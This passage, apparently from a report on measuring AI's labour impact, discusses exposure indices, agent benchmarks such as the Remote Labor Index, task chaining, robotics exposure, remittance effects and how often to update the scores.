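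AI has also improved on benchmarks since the 2023 ratings. Lund and colleagues put GPT-4, the model behind those ratings, at 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, a gain of 48 points. The 26 per cent that Lund and colleagues report comes from dividing one index value by another, which means little on a scale with no natural zero. Nobody knows how many more work tasks AI can do for each point gained, so the gain can't be converted into exposure.

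The 2023 alpha score, which gives no credit for added software, is surely too low now. Under zeta, which gives full credit, 47 per cent of all tasks are within AI's reach. That is close to the 41 per cent that score 50 or more at the agent stage, though the two rubrics are too different for an exact comparison. The 2023 raters seem to have anticipated much of what came later, so zeta may still work as a rough ceiling for text work.

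In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improves continuously and across the board, with little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. Old exposure scores should therefore become too low for most text work at about the same time. This is easier to correct than the errors that sudden jumps would cause, which would make a few scores badly wrong while the rest stayed accurate.

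### Tests of finished work

Ratings only estimate what AI could do. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from Upwork, including architecture, video, 3D models and data analysis, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work and a median price of $200. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent passes if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

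When the test came out in 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects, or 6 of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 now has the highest score, at 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects. Opus 4.8 passed 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3 per cent.

Some of the rise comes from a better set-up. The original test allowed $30 of computing per project, while the new one allows $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and adds a second agent that criticises the first agent's drafts. Even so, a forecaster who discounted exposure scores in 2025 because agents failed 97.5 per cent of real projects would have relied on a figure that went out of date within a year.

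The length of a project doesn't predict which work will stay safe from automation. Claude's success rate in Anthropic's usage data falls as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, AI agents did at least as well on projects that took professionals longer as on shorter ones. Agents can fail to transcribe music, but they can finish some digital art or code that would take a person hours.

The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, long-term projects and work that requires direct contact with clients, such as customer service. Customer service representatives account for about a quarter of the fall in young people's employment that Dominski and colleagues estimate, so a low score on the index is poor evidence that such jobs are safe.

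In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on regular tasks at their research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects, using the standards they apply to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 per cent on average, whereas AI had failed every task in a smaller test the organisation ran earlier. The scores give partial credit on a rubric, though, so a design that meets two thirds of the requirements may still need a designer to finish it.

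Brand and Burnham (2026) also caution, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, that the tasks in these benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do the whole job. The benchmarks are best at showing the speed of change.

### Tasks and jobs the data miss

An index can score only the tasks on its list. The international classification behind *The Jagged Global Economy* dates from 2008 and has no category for jobs that AI has created, such as prompt engineer. O\*NET is updated more often, but official lists still describe some fast-changing fields poorly. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, proposes a similar list for AI research to track how much of that work AI has taken over.

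Missing tasks make an index's underestimates hard to detect. If people start using AI for work that isn't on the task list, the software that sorts conversations will file it under the nearest listed task or drop it, and neither result will show that the index missed it. Missing tasks can also hide job growth, since many people may be employed to check the work of AI agents before any official list includes that task.

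Surveys can detect AI use in low-scoring jobs, but they provide little data on those jobs. Only three of the ten occupations whose exposure rose least in the staged index have an adoption figure: 35 per cent for dining-room attendants and similar helpers, 15 per cent for construction helpers and 11 per cent for housekeepers. Figures are missing for the other seven, including roofers and dishwashers, and for four of the ten occupations whose exposure rose most. Researchers therefore have fewer chances to find an underestimate than an overestimate, which would make underestimates appear somewhat rarer whatever the quality of the index.

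The 35 per cent figure may come from a very small sample. Even if it doesn't, it is weak evidence of a coming labour impact, because a helper who uses a chatbot to write a message to the manager counts as a user but still has to clear the tables.

### Steps that go to AI because of their neighbours

An index scores tasks one at a time, but a firm decides how to organise a whole process. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer and colleagues, models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several in a row. Passing work between a person and AI is costly, so a firm may give AI a step that the person does better.

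Suppose an analyst writes a monthly report by gathering figures (20 minutes), choosing which ones to highlight (5 minutes) and writing them up (20 minutes). AI can do the gathering and writing, but each time the analyst hands it one step or several consecutive steps, briefing it and checking the result takes 10 minutes. If AI also does the choosing, correcting its choices takes another 8 minutes.

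| Who does what | Analyst's time |
|---|---|
| Analyst does everything | 45 minutes |
| AI gathers and writes, analyst chooses | 25 minutes |
| AI does all three steps | 18 minutes |

The analyst takes 5 minutes to do the choosing step, compared with 8 using AI, so an index would rate the step unexposed. The firm is still better off giving it to AI, because that removes a handover. If the choosing came at the start of the process, the analyst could do it and then hand over everything else, for a total of 15 minutes. The exposure scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show in which case the analyst will lose the step.

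Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring steps, and that AI does more where the exposed steps are clustered. That fits the theory, although neighbouring steps are probably similar in other ways too. In the researchers' model, the return to better AI can fall for a while before it rises.

If AI did several consecutive tasks without handing work back to a person, an index would understate the impact on some jobs that look safe. An essential task protects a job only if the loss from giving it to AI is greater than the saving from fewer handovers. That protection can end before AI does the task as well as a person.

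### Customers who do the work themselves

A job can also shrink without anyone in it using AI. A shop owner who used to pay a designer for a logo may now make one with an AI model, and a new firm built around AI may win customers from an old one that never adopted it.

An exposure score can be too low when clients can use AI to do a job themselves, because the score treats some of the job's tasks as protected. Freelance designers meet clients, send quotes and chase payments, and the 2023 rubric rates tasks that need a high degree of human interaction as unexposed. When a client does the design alone, all of those tasks disappear along with the drawing. The Remote Labor Index measures this risk better than a task score does, because it tests whether a client would accept the finished product.

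Adoption surveys can mislead because they cover only the workers who remain. Suppose a town has 100 bookkeepers, of whom 30 use AI, and 40 of the others go out of business because their clients start using a chatbot to do their own accounts. A survey would then show adoption rising from 30 to 50 per cent, although no bookkeeper had started using AI. An exposure score of 60 for the job would still look like a ceiling on adoption, even though employment had fallen by 40 per cent.

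Chat logs can do better than surveys on this point because they record the task rather than the user's job. For example, some of a shop owner's conversations about accounts would count as AI use for bookkeeping. Spending records, such as those from Ramp, can also show clients moving from freelancers to AI.

### Work that other machines can do

Scores built for language models are a poor guide to a job's exposure to other kinds of AI. *Who Delegates to AI?* notes that the index based on reinforcement learning gives high scores to gas plant operators and railroad conductors, occupations that language-model indices miss. Physical jobs are the largest such gap, and researchers have started to score their exposure to robots.

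Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, applied the method of Felten and colleagues to 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. Of 774 occupations, pile-driver operators and sewing machine operators are the most exposed, and university language teachers are the least. Unlike exposure to generative AI, exposure to robots is higher in jobs with lower pay and education requirements. Sartor and colleagues do not consider what current robots can do or cost, and call their measure an upper bound.

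Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that current robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in the US, which take up 34 per cent of working hours, but mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, while nursing and general repair are not. Robots or language models could do about 80 per cent of all work, measured by time.

But robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 per cent of tasks. If prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. Low language-model exposure scores for physical jobs may therefore remain a fair guide to labour impact for a long time, even though they badly understate what machines can do.

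That forecast depends on past price trends, but the software that controls robots has been improving much faster than before. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot systems, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the three months to November. General language models now rank first and second, ahead of systems designed for robots. But robots are still slow, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and better software does not by itself make robot arms or grippers cheap.

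Including robots in an index makes underestimates rarer, but that alone does not make the index a better predictor. An index that rates 80 per cent of work as exposed will seldom fall below actual use, like the invented index that gave every job 100.

### Effects that arrive from elsewhere

AI's labour impact can reach people through a supplier or a relative abroad. *The Jagged Global Economy* cites a study of a large call centre where generative AI raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent. If the number of calls stayed the same, the centre would need 13 per cent fewer working hours. Many of the lost hours could be in India or the Philippines, where workers answer calls for foreign companies. If those companies instead installed AI software to answer the calls, a survey in the Philippines would find fewer jobs but no AI use.

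Murugan and colleagues also measure exposure through remittances, the money that migrants send home. Of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10 per cent of GDP, 18 score higher when the calculation includes remittances. Tajikistan has a low direct score of 0.222. Remittances equalled 48 per cent of its GDP in 2024, and about four fifths of the measured flow comes from Russia, which scores 0.298. With remittances included, Tajikistan's score rises to 0.300.

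This figure is probably too high as a measure of risk. Weighting Tajikistan's own score and the scores of the countries its remittances come from by the share of remittances in GDP would give only about 0.26, so *The Jagged Global Economy* appears to give remittances more weight than that. The calculation also assigns migrants the average exposure of the country where they work, although many do building work and other manual jobs that language models hardly affect. Still, AI's effects on jobs abroad can reach Tajikistan through remittances, and a comparison of exposure with AI use inside Tajikistan would miss this.

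### Renewing the scores

As AI improves, underestimates should become more common if researchers keep using the old scores, but not if they update them. In the hypothetical job below, AI can do 30 per cent of the tasks at the start.

| Share of the job's tasks | 2023 | 2026 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Workers use AI for | 3% | 24% | 48% |
| Frozen score minus use | +27 | +6 | −18 |
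| Renewed score minus use | +27 | +36 | +32 |

By 2029, use exceeds the frozen score, so that score is no longer a ceiling. The renewed score stays above use every year, so a researcher who keeps renewing it could report the same asymmetry indefinitely. Neither pattern shows whether the 2023 score predicted which jobs would adopt AI.

In the Claude data that Massenkoff and McCrory studied, people still rarely used AI for tasks that the 2023 scores rated as beyond it. Some fields have few such tasks: the chart Anthropic published with the study puts the theoretical limit for office work at 90 per cent of tasks. An index is more likely to understate AI's impact in jobs with middling scores, where AI has gained abilities that the 2023 rubric did not assume.

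Updating exposure scores every year seems about right for tracking what AI can do now. Leading companies released the first widely available reasoning model 22 months after the first widely available chatbot, and the first widely available agent eight months later, so a score updated every three years could have missed a whole stage. Some measures are easy to update continuously. *Who Delegates to AI?* compares O\*NET tasks with about 888,000 instruction files that developers have published for their AI agents, and researchers can repeat the count as people add more. However, these files come mostly from technically skilled early adopters, and they record what people have already built.

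If researchers update an index with a different rating model, a higher score could mean that AI has improved or that the new model tends to give higher scores. To separate the two, they can have the old and new models score the same tasks for the same stage of AI, then subtract the difference between those scores from the total change in the index.

The Remote Labor Index shows how large such an error can be. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on earlier models, and then applied it to two new ones. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 per cent for human evaluators, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 per cent. It still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Exposure raters judge descriptions of tasks rather than finished work, but they may also overstate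 what newer systems can do while ranking them correctly.

To test whether exposure leads adoption, each version of the index must be dated and stay available after the next one replaces it. Researchers can then compare the 2023 scores with use after 2023, and the 2026 scores only with use after 2026. Overwriting the old scores would bring back the hindsight problem that Diebold and Rudebusch found with the US leading index. Frequent updates also leave less time to see whether each version's scores lead adoption.

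With a series of dated scores, researchers can check whether outcomes change after a job's score rises, which they can't do with a single score. Dominski and colleagues did this for employment. They moved each occupation to its next score when the kind of AI that score covers came into wide use at work, and compared the occupation with itself over time. The number of workers under 30 was about 5 per cent lower for each standard deviation of additional exposure, a smaller fall than the 8 per cent in their three-year comparison. The same method could test adoption, but it would need different dates, because theirs already depend on adoption.
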